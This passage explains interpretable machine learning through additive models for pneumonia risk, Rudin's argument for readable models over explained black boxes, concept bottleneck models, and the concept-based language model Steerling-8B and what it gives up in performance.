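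Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used additive models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They had records of 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs for each, and kept 4,352 patients for testing. An additive model learns a curve for each input, which shows how much each value of that input raises or lowers the patient's risk score. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, and the model adds the curves to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.27, being 86 raises it by 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C raises it by at least 1. If all the other curves add nothing, an 86-year-old with such a fever scores at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk. A 40-year-old with the same fever has a risk of at least 19%.

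Some inputs interact, so the researchers also let the program add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. The program kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One showed that cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients.

### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, an earlier project had used the same records to study which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. Another method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

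The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would send home the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks, which nobody could read, had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried more about what else the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression, the same type of model as the bank's first formula, although its AUC on one data set was only 0.77, compared with 0.86 for a neural network.

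Two decades later, the additive model learned the same asthma pattern, but in a graph that anyone could see. A doctor could delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The model also learned two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to be protective, possibly for the same reason as asthma.

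Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Deleting the asthma term might even have lowered the model's measured accuracy.

Still, a graph helps only if the reader notices something odd in it. If intensive care had exactly cancelled out the danger of asthma, the graph would have been flat, and a doctor might have overlooked it. Caruana and colleagues also warn against treating the curves as evidence of causation. For example, risk jumps at about age 67, which could reflect retirement and changes in insurance, another input, or chance.

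### How much accuracy the curves cost

The researchers compared their models with two unreadable kinds, random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. They repeated the comparison on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
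| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and missed first place by 0.0002 on the other. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the additive model. Logistic regression did noticeably worse on the second task. How much accuracy is lost depends on the kind of readable model, and fitting curves instead of straight lines can recover much of it.

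The second model, however, has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to take in. Doctors can instead sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 matter.

Some questions about additive models are hard to answer even when every curve is visible. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that determining whether an input can ever change a yes-or-no decision is generally coNP-complete. Even a rising income curve affects the decision only if the other curves can bring some applicant close enough to the cutoff, and checking that may mean trying a huge number of combinations. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast if each input has only a few possible values, because a program can sort the inputs by importance, as it could with Marta's answers.

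Plots of the curves can also mislead. In a neural additive model, a small neural network computes each curve, and people usually plot it by sampling some points. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a curve may dip between those points, so a decision can look safe when a small change in one input would reverse it. The paper's program proves how low each curve can go within a chosen range and sorts the inputs accordingly. It can then find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision within that range. After the sorting, this takes about ten checks for a model with 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods needed about 1,000 and could return a larger set.

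### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

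An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, the American bail tool. Because the formula used race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on it too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only inputs that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. This objection applies to substitute models such as LIME's, but not to a counterfactual checked by running the original model.

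Rudin also argues that black boxes often bring no gain in accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

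share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, each rule has to reduce the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, but only about 3% of forms with three entries.

Her other main example is a 2018 contest run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead. It was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

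Rudin helped create both CORELS and the winning entry, so neither is independent evidence. Matching COMPAS also doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be readable if the company published it. The contest is a better test, as are the studies Rudin cites in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as readable ones. All of this evidence is at least eight years old and doesn't cover newer methods.

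Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain why readable models might do well in many fields: if many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably readable. That is plausible but not guaranteed, and someone still has to find the readable model.

Rudin accepts that this takes work. Finding the best short list of rules is hard in the worst case, although CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Experts also have to decide what "readable" means in their field and construct suitable inputs. That effort can improve accuracy. When Rudin's team worked on New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, but reading the results helped them find errors in the data and improve the predictions significantly.

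A company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone could copy, so Rudin proposes changing the incentives. Regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder regulation would require sellers to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. It would be easier to adopt, but sellers would have little reason to look hard for a readable model that competes with their own product.

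### When the inputs mean nothing by themselves

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data with meaningful inputs. She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, and that there is no clear definition of a readable image model. An additive model with a brightness curve for each pixel would explain its outputs faithfully but be useless.

Rudin and colleagues built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. A network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network adds up these similarities, so the comparisons are part of its calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But many unreadable layers still come before the comparisons, so a person can see that the network treats two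 throats as similar without knowing which details make it do so.

Another approach uses concepts that people already have. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. One part of the network gives the input a score for each concept on a list, such as "striped crown" or "short bill". A second part predicts the bird's species from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. If the first part misses a striped crown, a person can correct the score and recalculate the prediction.

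Training such a model requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and any list of concepts will leave something out. The model can also suffer from concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing its score would affect the output exactly as the explanation implies, but the reader would wrongly attribute the whole effect to sports. Leakage can arise because training rewards accuracy, which extra information in the scores may improve.

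### A language model that adds up concepts

Guide Labs applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that it presented in August 2026. The model uses the company's library of 33,732 labelled concepts. To cover what the library leaves out, it also has about three times as many unlabelled concepts, which it learns during training. Just before the model chooses a word, it gives each candidate a score:

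score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Each concept adds its activation, multiplied by how strongly it favours the word, to the word's score. If "football" has an activation of 0.9 and adds 2 points to the score for "goal" per unit of activation, it contributes 1.8. If the other labelled concepts contribute 0.5, the unlabelled ones 1.2 and the remainder 0.5, the score is 4. Removing "football" at this step, with the other terms held fixed, lowers the score to exactly 2.2.

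This exactness doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because the remainder is defined as whatever they leave out. The size of the remainder is more informative. By the developers' measure, the concepts account for about 88% of the scores in the model before instruction training. The developers considered dropping the remainder, but kept it because dropping it from a smaller trial model hurt performance too much.

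That figure includes the unlabelled concepts and ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the labelled concepts contribute 5, the unlabelled ones −4 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share comes out as 90%, although the remainder makes up half of the final score of 2.

### Giving "absent" a meaning

Steerling-8B also scores the words in its prompt by their influence on the output. Guide Labs trained the model to restore missing text, to avoid the unrealistic inputs that SHAP can create when it removes something. During training, a program replaced random words with a special mask, and the model learned to predict the originals from the remaining words. The mask therefore came to mean that a position holds no information.

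The developers score each word with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. This is more sensible than using a row of zeros, which has no particular meaning in an ordinary language model. But the method also averages over blends of the mask and the word, and the model was trained only on whole words and whole masks. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a positive Integrated Gradients score need not mean that more of an input would raise the output, and a better baseline doesn't change that.

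### What Steerling-8B gave up

Madsen and colleagues tested how much concepts hurt performance by training smaller models with and without them, using amounts of computing power that varied about a thousandfold. Adding concepts changed how quickly the error fell with more computing power, but only by a small amount that was fixed for each type of network. They found no penalty that grew with scale. The smallest models make this comparison less reliable, because the concept part made up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The developers think this exaggerated how quickly the models with concepts improved.

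For the full-sized model, they compared average test scores, in per cent, with those of other developers' models:

| Model | Before instruction training (seven tests) | After instruction training (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
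| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 10% below their average and 23% below the best of them. After instruction training, it scored about 25% below their average. All of these models are small and far behind the strongest ones of 2026.

Readability is not the only cause of these gaps. Steerling-8B also had less training, and its developers report mistakes, such as masking too much text late in the first stage and including too little mathematics and code. They later repaired some of the damage. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without concepts, trained on the same data, would better isolate the effect of readability. Guide Labs also offers Steerling-8B through its own product, so it has a commercial interest in showing that readability reduces performance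 only slightly.

### What stays unreadable

Madsen and colleagues claim only that people can use the model to answer specified questions, such as how much each concept contributed to a word, not that they can understand the whole model. About 96% of the parameters lie outside the concept part, mostly in ordinary layers that determine which concepts become active. If "football" is active in a passage about tax law, the sum of the concept contributions shows how that affects the next word but not why "football" became active.

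The names may also be incomplete. In a study of 100 concepts from the library, people who saw only the words most typical of texts with a given concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. In a follow-up on 34 concepts, they rated the library's names above names that other people had written. These results suggest that the names generally suit the texts, but they can't show whether a concept's activation inside the model also carries something else.

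To limit leakage, the developers often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels during training. They phased this out later because those labels aren't available when people use the model. Instruction training then nearly doubled a measure of overlap between the labelled and unlabelled concepts, which makes it harder to tell which of them produced an output.

Control over one word's score also doesn't guarantee control over what the model writes. When the developers first tried to steer the text by strengthening concepts in earlier layers, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength they tried. Steering improved after extra training for this purpose, reaching 1.15 out of 2 on a score that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Simply describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.
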